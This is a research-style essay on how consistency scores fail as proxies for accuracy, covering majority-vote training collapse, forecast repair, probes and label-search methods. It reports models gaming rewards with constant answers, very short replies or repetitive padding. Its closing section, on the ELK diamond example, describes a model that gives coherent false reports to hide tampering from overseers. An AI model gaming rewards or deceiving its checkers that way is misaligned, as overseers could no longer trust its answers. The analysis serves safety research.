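In a run by Rahman and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution of a certain strength, it correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. In a mechanics problem it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its responses agreed, so each one earned the full reward of 1. The model could evidently still solve some questions, but its final answers no longer depended on its solutions.

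### From converging reasoning to a constant answer

Sharpening on separate questions cannot by itself produce these results. If the model converged on its initial majority answer to every question, accuracy would level off near that of the initial majority vote and stay there.

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, observed such a plateau when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Agreement rose much faster under majority voting than under gold rewards and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Majority-vote training raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22%, so most of the answers were still wrong.

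Early in training, agreement rises because different lines of reasoning more often reach the same result, and correct reasoning about a mathematics problem can reach only one. Later, agreement comes from giving every problem the same answer, and by then the model has abandoned most of its initial majority answers. Shafayat and colleagues point out that an identical response to every prompt earns the maximum majority-vote reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, similarly warn that a model could collect the reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

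Always giving the right answer would earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which is easier to learn. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that on difficult problems it is easier for the model to give up its previous knowledge than to learn to solve them. This would explain why collapse came sooner on DAPO than on MATH.

This shift matches the version of extremal Goodhart in which the relation between metric and goal changes. No amount of data from the first stage would reveal the second, because a constant answer does not contribute to agreement until the second stage.

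Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tracked the change by counting the distinct final answers in each batch of different problems. The number fell rapidly as accuracy collapsed. Eventually all responses had the same answer, both within a batch and across batches.

### How one answer spreads across questions

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses a simplified model to explain why one answer can take over. Each of N questions has two possible answers, plus and minus. The logit of plus on question i is

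zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ affects only that question, v affects all of them and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If the model answers plus with probability p and each vote uses three samples, the average push on a question's logit is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive when plus is ahead and negative when minus is. The logit then changes at the rate

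dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩,

where ⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all questions. The part with 1/N is ordinary sharpening, which slows down as N grows because each question comes up less often. The part with λ² does not slow down, because every question contributes to v.

If half the questions lean towards plus and half towards minus, their pushes on v cancel. But sampling noise will tilt v slightly one way, say towards plus. When p is between 0.21 and 0.79, F increases with p, so the tilt strengthens the push from questions that lean towards plus and weakens the opposite push from the others. ⟨F⟩ then becomes positive and the tilt grows. On questions where the model is more certain, with p outside this range, F decreases with p and the tilt fades.

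Collapse thus depends on a race. If individual questions sharpen quickly, they leave the range between 0.21 and 0.79 before the tilt is large enough to change any answers. With many questions they sharpen slowly, and the tilt wins. In Ding's simulations this happened when N exceeded roughly

2.6 / ( λ² ln(F*/F₀) ),

where F* = 0.096 is the largest value that F can take and F₀ is its size at the start of training. For λ = 0.1, a purely illustrative value, the limit is about 500 questions if the preferred answers start with a probability of 0.62. It rises to about 4,500 if they start at 0.73. Above 0.79 a small tilt always fades, however many questions there are.

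In real training, the number of problems does affect whether the model collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems each. The model stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, the 32-problem set never led to collapse, while the 512-problem set always did. The model saw each of the 32 problems 600 times without collapsing, so repetition alone does not cause collapse. Once all responses to a problem agree, that problem stops producing updates, so training on a small set soon stops changing the model.

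He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, all the majority answers were wrong, but the model's accuracy on other competition problems had improved. A model's answers can therefore agree completely and be wrong on a few questions without the whole model collapsing.

Ding also tested the explanation on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network never collapsed when Ding removed the shared direction from its output, but it did when Ding restored the direction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though only in a small network. Predictions based on measurements taken before training were less successful. They ranked runs by risk of collapse but underestimated how often collapse happened, partly because the links between questions changed during training.

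Hwang and colleagues' experiments provide some support for this in language models. When they trained 64 questions together, the initially leading answer won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained the questions separately. Shared parameters can therefore move a model away from its own majority answer to a question.

### Why full agreement carries no information

Agreement can stop working as a filter even if the model never reaches a constant answer. Suppose the majority answer is right on 40% of questions. Before training, 70% of the right majority answers and 20% of the wrong ones have an agreement of at least 0.9. The share of right answers above this threshold is then

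0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.70.

Now suppose that sharpening raises agreement above 0.9 on every question without changing any majority answer. Every answer then passes the threshold, but only 40% are right. The majority answers are no worse than before, but a developer who set the threshold before training would still expect 70% of the accepted answers to be right. In a collapsed model, accuracy drops further, to the share of questions for which the one answer the model always gives is correct.

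The reward loses its value for training in a similar way. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses the common form of GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share v of the responses gives the majority answer, the advantages are

√((1 − v)/v) for these responses and −√(v/(1 − v)) for the rest.

When 10 of 16 responses agree, each of those 10 gets an advantage of 0.77 and each of the other 6 gets −1.29. When 15 agree, the advantages are 0.26 and −3.87. If the one remaining response is the only correct one, it receives the largest penalty possible in a group of 16. Once all 16 agree, all advantages are zero, and any correction has to come from the KL penalty or from updates on other questions.

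### Whether collapse is inevitable

He and colleagues regard collapse as a fundamental limitation of rewards that come from the model itself, and as inevitable once training goes beyond what the model knows. Their evidence is strong for an ordinary majority-vote reward on a large, difficult set of problems. But several runs, including some of their own, did not collapse.

| Source | Model and training questions | Outcome |
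|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all of DAPO | Decline after 400 to 600 steps |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, easiest third of DAPO | No collapse in three passes |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, DAPO | Collapse by step 200 |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | More than 80% of rewards correct throughout |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, 1,024 science questions | Collapse after about 500 steps |
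| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1,024 mathematics questions | No collapse |
| Ye and colleagues | Three models, 7,500 mathematics problems, no direct training of the final answer | No collapse |

The two runs by Shafayat and colleagues are a fair comparison because three passes through a third of DAPO take as many steps as one pass through all of it, roughly 1,090. The run on the full set had collapsed well before then. On the easy third, agreement quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, so the model had little to gain from giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues accept that this run might still collapse with more training.

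Most of the stable models in the table had already had extra training in mathematics or reasoning. Rahman and colleagues prepared a Llama base model in a similar way, with mathematical pretraining and written-out reasoning, and it also improved with majority-vote rewards, unlike Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model's prior abilities therefore affect whether this kind of training works.

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that collapse isn't inevitable, because they kept a consistency score as the reward. They rewarded each response with the share of responses in its group that had the same final answer, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. But they blocked the gradient from the words of the final answer, so training could raise agreement only by changing the reasoning that came before it. All three models remained stable. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on nine benchmarks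 was 43.3%, compared with 43.9% for gold rewards and 41.4% for the best version that ordinary majority voting produced before collapse. This suggests that training the final answer directly causes much of the problem, which fits the science model that calculated 68.4 grams and then wrote 0. In principle, though, a model could still learn reasoning that always ends in the same answer.

Any of the stable runs might still have collapsed with more training. The most stable DAPO settings of He and colleagues also looked safe for most of 1,000 steps. Still, the results contradict the claim that any reward for agreement ruins a model within a run of ordinary length. A developer who uses an ordinary majority-vote reward on thousands of hard questions should expect collapse, but much less is known about the exceptions. Wilson and colleagues also think it is unclear when training without labels works.

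The timing also varies too much for a developer to copy a safe number of steps from another project. He et al. defined the collapse step as the point at which less than 1% of the rewards match the gold rewards. They trained seven models under identical settings chosen to speed up collapse, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with gold rewards. Within a single run, however, the turning point can be similar across different sets of problems. When Shafayat et al. trained on DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so a small labelled sample was enough to show when to stop.

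## Testing whether an intervention improves the answers or only the score

A model that answers 1 to every problem gives perfectly consistent answers without solving the problems. This kind of collapse is easy to spot, but milder interventions can also raise a consistency score without making the answers more accurate. This is causal Goodhart, in which an intervention meant to raise the score breaks the connection between consistency and accuracy that made the score informative.

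### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by the point at which the regulator intervenes.

Sometimes the regulator changes a factor that affects both the goal and the metric. For consistency scores, that factor is knowledge. A model with more knowledge about an election should forecast it better, and its forecasts for related questions should fit together better because they draw on the same facts. Adding knowledge therefore raises both accuracy and consistency, but it can make the score less useful for comparing models. Suppose that accuracy and score each equal a model's knowledge plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that knowledge has a standard deviation of 1 across models. Accuracy and score then have a correlation of 0.8. If training brings every model close to the same high level, so that the standard deviation of knowledge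 is only 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2 because the differences between scores are now mostly noise.

In other cases the goal affects the metric through an intermediate variable, and the regulator sets that variable. A model that has learned an answer puts most of its probability on it, so repeated samples agree. Lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, concentrates the probability whether or not the model has learned the answer. If a one-word answer has a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative has 0.4, halving the temperature raises the first probability to 0.69, and halving it again raises it to 0.84. Agreement goes up, but the most common answer stays the same, so it is no more likely to be right.

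Finally, the regulator can set the metric directly, for example by overwriting a forecast so that it fits another one.

In *On the Strength of Goodhart's Law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three relationships between the goal, the proxy and the data a model learns from. They conclude that learning without accounting for the causal structure can make the proxy diverge from the goal.

A correlation measured beforehand can't show which of these will happen, because it is compatible with all of them. Someone has to intervene and then measure accuracy.

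### Repairing forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues did this for forecasts. Their arbitrage violation is the profit of a trader who moves inconsistent prices to consistent ones, so calculating it also produces a set of consistent forecasts. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, uses these to correct a base model. Given a question, it works as follows:

1. It writes one or more related questions, such as the negation.
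2. It asks the base model for a forecast on each question separately.
3. It calculates the consistent forecasts to which the trader would move the prices.
4. It returns the new forecast for the original question.

For two paraphrases, step 3 averages the log-odds of the forecasts. For negation, it averages the log-odds of the direct forecast and of 1 minus the forecast for the negation. If the direct forecast is 0.5 and the forecast for the negation is 0.6, it averages the log-odds of 0.5 and 0.4, which are 0 and −0.41. The result is −0.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.45. When the system applies several rules in turn, it weights the current forecast by the number of forecasts that have gone into it, so that the last rule doesn't count for too much.

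ArbitrageForecaster's answers can still be inconsistent with each other, because it writes new related questions for every question it receives. Suppose the base model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster then answers about 0.55 to the first question but about 0.65 to the second. Paleka and colleagues therefore also applied the system to its own output, for up to four rounds. Doing this with all ten rules was too expensive, because one round takes 49 model calls per question and each further round multiplies that number by 49. They estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o mini as the base model.

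They tested negation, paraphrase, both together, and expected evidence. For expected evidence, they repeated the repair with a new related question each time instead of applying the system to its own output. The table shows average violations and Brier scores on the news questions after four rounds or repetitions. Lower is better for both.

| Rule used for repair | Violation of that rule, before and after | Violation of the conditional rule | Violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
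|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved consistency on the rule it used, but its effect on the other rules varied. Repairing negation more than doubled the violations of the conditional rule and made the forecasts less consistent overall. The Brier score got worse in both set-ups that included negation and slightly better in the other two. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repair did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

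The negation result is odd because violations of the "and" rule rose from 0.006 to 0.035, while those of the "or" rule fell from 0.007 to 0.001. The repair may have raised the forecasts for compound events, which would explain the difference. A forecast for "P and Q" that is too high breaks the "and" and conditional rules, while a higher forecast for "P or Q" is more likely to be at least as high as the forecasts for P and for Q separately, as the "or" rule requires. The repair would have this effect if the base model gave too little probability to long negated questions. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

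### The improvement that coherence guarantees

The poor Brier scores are surprising because a theorem seems to imply the opposite. Probability theorists call a set of forecasts coherent if some probability distribution could produce all of them. *Dominating countably many forecasts*, a 2014 paper in the Annals of Statistics, explains that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti distinguished two senses of coherence. In the first, no set of bets guarantees the forecaster a loss. In the second, no rival set of forecasts has a lower squared error in every possible outcome.

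Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a general version of the second result. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a lower total error in every possible outcome. No such replacement exists for a coherent set. The theorem covers all continuous proper scoring rules, meaning those under which a forecaster expects the best score from stating its real probability. (They add up the scores of the separate forecasts, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later versions that do not need this.)

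For squared error, the proof is geometric. Treat the forecasts for n events as a point f in n-dimensional space. Each possible outcome is a point v whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for those that do not. De Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points. They form a convex set, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Let g be the point of this set nearest to f. The angle at g between the direction back to f and the direction to any outcome v is at least 90 degrees, since otherwise moving from g towards v would bring the point closer to f. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

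‖v − g‖² ≤ ‖v − f‖² − ‖g − f‖².

Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts therefore reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever happens.

For an event and its negation, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The coherent forecast nearest to (0.5, 0.6) is (0.45, 0.55), at a squared distance of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

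| Forecasts for the event and its negation | Total squared error if the event happens | Total squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 (incoherent) | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 (nearest coherent) | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (coherent) | 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

The repair reduces the error by 0.005 in both cases. But the coherent forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have an error of 1.62 if the event happens, more than twice that of the incoherent pair. The theorem applies only to comparisons between a set of forecasts and certain coherent replacements for it, so it does not imply that a coherent forecaster is more accurate than an incoherent one.

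The arbitrage violation measures a guaranteed improvement of this kind. It is the trader's profit in the least favourable outcome, where profit is the logarithmic score of the new forecasts minus that of the old ones, summed over the questions. If the violation is 0.01, the forecaster could have improved its total logarithmic score by at least 0.01 whatever the outcome. The violation does not measure how much error would remain after that improvement.

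### Why repair can make a forecast worse

The guarantee applies to the sum of the errors, but users usually care about one question. In the example, if the event happens, the squared error for the event rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, while the error for its negation falls from 0.36 to 0.3025. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two forecasts, so the guarantee does not apply to the Brier score of its answers.

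Suppose a repair simply averages a direct forecast a and an implied forecast b, where b is 1 minus the forecast for the negation. If their squared errors are E_a and E_b, the average has a squared error of

(E_a + E_b)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

This is lower than E_a only if E_b exceeds E_a by less than (a − b)²/2. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the implied forecast must be worse by less than 0.005. Averaging helps when the two forecasts are about equally accurate and hurts when the related question is much harder for the model.

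One round of negation repair worsened the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204. If the repair roughly averaged each original forecast with the one implied by the negated question, the implied forecasts must have had a Brier score of at least 0.223, so the model was considerably less accurate on the negated questions. Potash's experiments had a related problem, because the size of the gap between two estimates could not be used to tell which was worse.

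Even a perfect repair can remove only a little error. If the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1 + e, moving them to the nearest coherent pair lowers their total Brier score by e²/2, or e²/4 per forecast. An excess of 0.1 gives a reduction of 0.0025 per forecast, and a reduction of 0.01 requires an excess of 0.2. The formula for negation violations implies that e² is never larger than the violation, so GPT-4o mini's average violation of 0.036 limits the reduction to 0.009 per forecast, averaged over each event and its negation. The forecasts for the events alone got worse by twice that amount.

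The choice of repair also matters, because ArbitrageForecaster is guaranteed to improve the logarithmic score but can increase the squared error. Its log-odds repair changes forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its negation to about 0.966 and 0.034. If the event does not happen, the total squared error rises from 1.77 to 1.87. Moving to the nearest coherent pair in squared distance, 0.94 and 0.06, would have lowered it by 0.005. The theorem behind the guarantee also requires the questions to have exactly the logical relation that the rule assumes, but a language model writes the related questions and can get a deadline or condition slightly wrong.

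The improvements in the other two set-ups may not come from consistency either. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts for paraphrases could have lowered the Brier score by only about 0.003, given their average violation of 0.013, yet one round lowered it by 0.009. The rest of the improvement may be chance, or the model may have forecast the reworded questions better. Expected-evidence repair makes the model consider new questions that bear on the original one, which could help even without the arithmetic that enforces consistency. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing this repair with a model that reasons about the same questions before it answers.

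### Rewards for short and repetitive answers

Training can raise a score in more ways than editing a forecast can, because it can change anything about a response that affects the reward. Length and wording, for example, are often much easier to change than accuracy.

He et al. found clear cases when they compared five rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each. One reward was based on majority vote, and the other four were based on the model's confidence in its own response. Confidence is closely related to agreement because a confident model tends to repeat itself across samples.

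The probability reward is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response:

r = π(y₁) × π(y₂) × … × π(y_T).

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token response gets 0.00003. The model can therefore increase its reward much more by leaving out its reasoning than by improving it. In training, its responses became very short while its confidence rose. He and colleagues expect that normalizing for length, for example by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, would reduce this bias.

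Two other rewards do average over tokens, and they failed in the opposite way, with models trained on them producing repetitive text. Both rewards use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Repeated text is easy to predict, so padding an answer with it lowers the average entropy. If 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 100 repeated tokens with an average entropy of 0.01, the overall average falls to 0.255, although the entropy of the reasoning hasn't changed.

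Majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform, deteriorated more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues think majority voting avoids the problems with length and repetition because it depends only on the final answer. This protects it from shortcuts in the wording, but not from the constant answers described in the previous section.

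### Probes that find something other than truth

A consistency score can also mislead researchers who use it to find out what a model internally represents as true. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search for this purpose in 2022. The method trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing text). *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers take a question, such as whether a claim is true, and append "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy's activation, and do the same for the "No" copies, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Then they train the probe to give opposite and confident verdicts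 on the two copies.

If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the "Yes" and "No" versions, the original method minimizes the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first part is a negation check. The second part penalizes the probe for answering 0.5 to both versions, which would pass the check.

Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that features other than truth can satisfy these conditions just as well. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, such as whether the claim concerns an animal. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. A probe for animals therefore does as well as a perfect probe for truth. Both parts of the formula also stay the same if p⁺ and p⁻ trade places, so reversing a perfect truth probe's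 verdicts on any half of the questions leaves the loss at zero.

The proof allows the probe to be any function. A real linear probe can use only features that the activations represent linearly, and whether it finds truth depends on whether truth is the most prominent of these features.

Canavan and colleagues tested this with a range of methods that use no labels for the target task. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to distinguish correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. When the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2. In another experiment, the models classified statements from a fact-checking website. Although the prompt was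 about factual correctness, almost all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

The methods also gave confident answers to questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, for which they wanted intermediate scores. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but all were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A loss that rewards decisive answers to every question rewards them even when there is no right answer.

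### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome Farquhar's objection with a stronger form of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization, assigns labels to a whole dataset and then trains the model on them. It looks for the labels with the highest value of

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I.

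The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the pretrained model can predict each label yᵢ for example xᵢ from the other examples and their labels. The term I counts logical contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same problem as correct, and α sets the balance between them. Labels should be easy to predict from one another when they all follow a single concept that the model understands.

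The search begins with eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest U. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it may still keep the change, but the probability of doing so is lower for larger falls and later in the search.

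The results were much better than those of contrast-consistent search, even though Wen and colleagues chose that method's best layer and direction after seeing the accuracy.

| Dataset | Contrast-consistent search | Internal coherence maximization | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics solutions) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
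| Alpaca (helpful and harmless responses) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5%, with labels from crowdworkers |

Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun but telling the model only to judge which was better. The resulting labels were no more accurate than guessing. This is hardly surprising, since nobody could have guessed the rule from the instruction, but the same would happen if the truth about a difficult question were less prominent in the model than a popular belief about it.

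*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defends the general approach against this worry. It argues that most coherent but false sets of labels start with a much lower score because they contradict what the pretrained model has already learned from its training data. This is a good reply to the claim that any consistent fiction would do equally well, but it is weaker where the training data favour a mistake, or where the model recognizes something like political leaning more easily than truth. Canavan and colleagues found the same problem with political leaning in a less compute-intensive method that repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They did not test internal coherence maximization itself.

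Some of the original success may also have little to do with coherence. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. On Alpaca, showing the model one randomly labelled example brought it within a percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled examples. The random label could not teach it which responses were better, so the example must have helped in some other way, perhaps by clarifying the task or format. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training the model on its own first guesses, after removing contradictions, worked almost as well as training on true labels. These datasets are evidently too easy to show that maximizing mutual predictability caused the original success.

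On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule may have revealed part of the answer key. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule treated labels as consistent only if answers with the same label actually had the same truth value and answers with different labels had different ones. Applying this rule requires knowing which answers share a truth value, so the resulting score is not independent of the correct answers. For example, several incompatible answers to a question about Europe's largest non-capital city were all false. The rule allowed the model to label them all true or all false, and since they obviously contradicted each other, all false was the easy choice.

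Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original results with the published code and the same settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the algorithm's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. They point out that stopping at the peak would require correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Other researchers told them of similar problems, but the cause is unknown. These problems are therefore weaker evidence against the method than the success of the simple alternatives.

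### An intervention test

A developer can find out whether an intervention improves the answers by comparing three versions of the model on labelled questions: the original, one with the intervention, and a control that receives the same amount of extra computation or training but no consistency signal. For a forecast repair that makes eight model calls, the control could average eight forecasts of the original question. For a training reward, the control could be trained with a random reward or one that depends only on the format of the response.

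The control matters because accuracy can rise even when the signal is wrong, as it did when He and colleagues trained a model on problems whose majority answers were wrong. An improvement over the original model is therefore weak evidence that the consistency signal identifies correct answers, so the second model should beat the control.

The labels used to test an intervention must not influence it, including its settings and the decision of when to stop. A developer who uses labels to pick the best training step needs a separate labeled set to measure the result. The questions must also be hard enough to reveal differences between methods. Almost any reasonable method would have passed on Alpaca and GSM8K.

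For forecasts, the developer should compare squared errors question by question, since the same questions are hard for all three versions. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 780 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score. The error on the original questions is worth reporting separately from the total over all related questions, because some reduction in the total is almost automatic by the theorem of Predd and colleagues.

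The developer should also keep some consistency rules out of the intervention and check each of them separately, because an average can hide a pattern like the one after negation repair, where "or" violations nearly vanished and conditional violations doubled. Improvement on the unused rules is some evidence that the model has become better informed, but the developer still needs the labels, because a forecaster that moves towards 0.5 on every question will improve on several rules at once without knowing any more.

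If the score rises and accuracy does not, the developer needs to find out what else changed. To check for length and repetition, the developer can remove repeated passages, correct for length and recalculate the score. For other features, a randomized test works better. The developer adds an irrelevant opinion in favour of a randomly chosen answer and counts how often the model's verdict matches it. If the opinion has no effect and there are two answers, the verdict will match it about half the time, and 400 questions are enough to measure this rate to within 5 percentage points. A rate clearly above half shows that the opinion affects the verdict.

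The intervention passes if the 95% confidence interval for its gain in accuracy over the control lies above zero. Negation repair as Paleka and colleagues ran it would not pass, since it raised the Brier score. Paraphrase and expected-evidence repair might, but nobody can tell without the control. An intervention that fails may still be useful if consistency has value in itself, for example when a company publishes forecasts that have to add up. The company should check that any loss of accuracy is acceptably small and should not advertise the drop in violations as a sign of better forecasts.

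After an intervention passes this test, the developer has to remeasure the correlation between score and accuracy before using the score for anything else, because successful training can weaken that correlation.

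## Checking whether a capable model could pass without being right

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that can predict roughly how someone will check its answers for consistency, has a goal that accurate answers do not always serve, and chooses answers because they will both pass the check and advance that goal. If any of these conditions is missing, the failure belongs to one of the other mechanisms, however deceitful the answers look. For example, a model that drifts into answering 0 to every question is not trying to fool anyone, and neither is a probe that detects political leaning instead of truth.

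An evaluator can expose an accidental shortcut by changing the check, because the shortcut stays the same, but an agent can adapt to the new check.

### Incentives and anticipation

Manheim and Garrabrant call it a cobra effect when the regulator's reward creates the problem, and adversarial misalignment when the agent already has its own goal and anticipates the regulator's selection. Their model of adversarial misalignment is Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people corrupt the indicators used to make decisions about them.

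The regulator's filter can greatly help the agent. In the formulas given earlier, the agent's metric is its own goal multiplied by X, the unrelated feature in the regulator's metric. If both goals and X are independent and standard normal, the correlation between the agent's metric and its goal is zero across all states, but it rises to 0.56 in the top half of states on the regulator's metric and 0.93 in the top 1%. With a consistency score, X could be the care that went into making the answers fit together. An agent that takes this care mainly with answers that serve its own goal gains more from a strict filter than from a loose one.

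| Subtype | What the agent does | Example with a consistency score | Can ordinary training produce it without intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial misalignment in general | Acts on its own goal in anticipation of the regulator's selection | A model avoids contradictions only where it expects someone to compare its answers | No |
| Campbell's law | Picks its own metric after learning the regulator's | A model gives false answers only where it can keep them coherent | No |
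| Normal cobra effect | Responds to a reward by changing a factor that the regulator had ignored | A model gives every question the same answer | Yes |
| Non-causal cobra effect | Responds to a reward by selecting harder on the metric | A contractor paid for agreement submits the most consistent of 1,000 models | Yes |

Ordinary training can produce the last two because a training reward works like the bounty on cobras, except that gradient updates can raise the reward without the understanding that the cobra breeders had of the bounty. If no agent represents the check, these failures are causal, extremal or regressional effects. Campbell's law requires an agent that knows the metric in advance, such as a human developer preparing a leaderboard entry or a model that has learned during training what kind of check to expect. Training can therefore create the conditions for intentional cheating,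 but a high score obtained through a shortcut does not show that it has done so.

### A coherent account of a false belief

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how a model could pass consistency checks without revealing what it knows. The example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. Some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video still looks normal. The predictor can forecast this video correctly only if its calculations somehow take the tampering into account.

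The developers train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The two give identical answers on the training cases. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces them. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

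A human simulator can match the labels by imitating the people who write them, without any intent to deceive. It becomes adversarial if the model also has a goal that people's mistaken beliefs would serve. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong and the model knows that it is wrong. The clearest sign that the model knows this is that it correctly predicts the effects of a theft while denying that the theft took place.

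Checks on logically related questions can't distinguish the two reporters. Suppose that the camera shows the diamond and that an untampered camera is always right. The table shows a set of probabilities each reporter might give when the diamond is probably gone.

| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, no tampering | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Diamond safe, tampering | 0.01 | 0.06 |
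| Diamond stolen, tampering | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Forecast that the diamond is safe | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Forecast of tampering | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Forecast that the diamond is safe, given tampering | 0.50 | 0.0625 |
| Squared error of the first forecast, if the diamond is gone | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Both reporters pass the conditional rule (the table's second row), since 0.02 × 0.50 is 0.01 for the human simulator and 0.96 × 0.0625 is 0.06 for the direct translator. They also pass the other nine rules, because each reporter takes all its forecasts from one probability distribution. Adding more rules of this kind would not help, since every probability distribution satisfies them.

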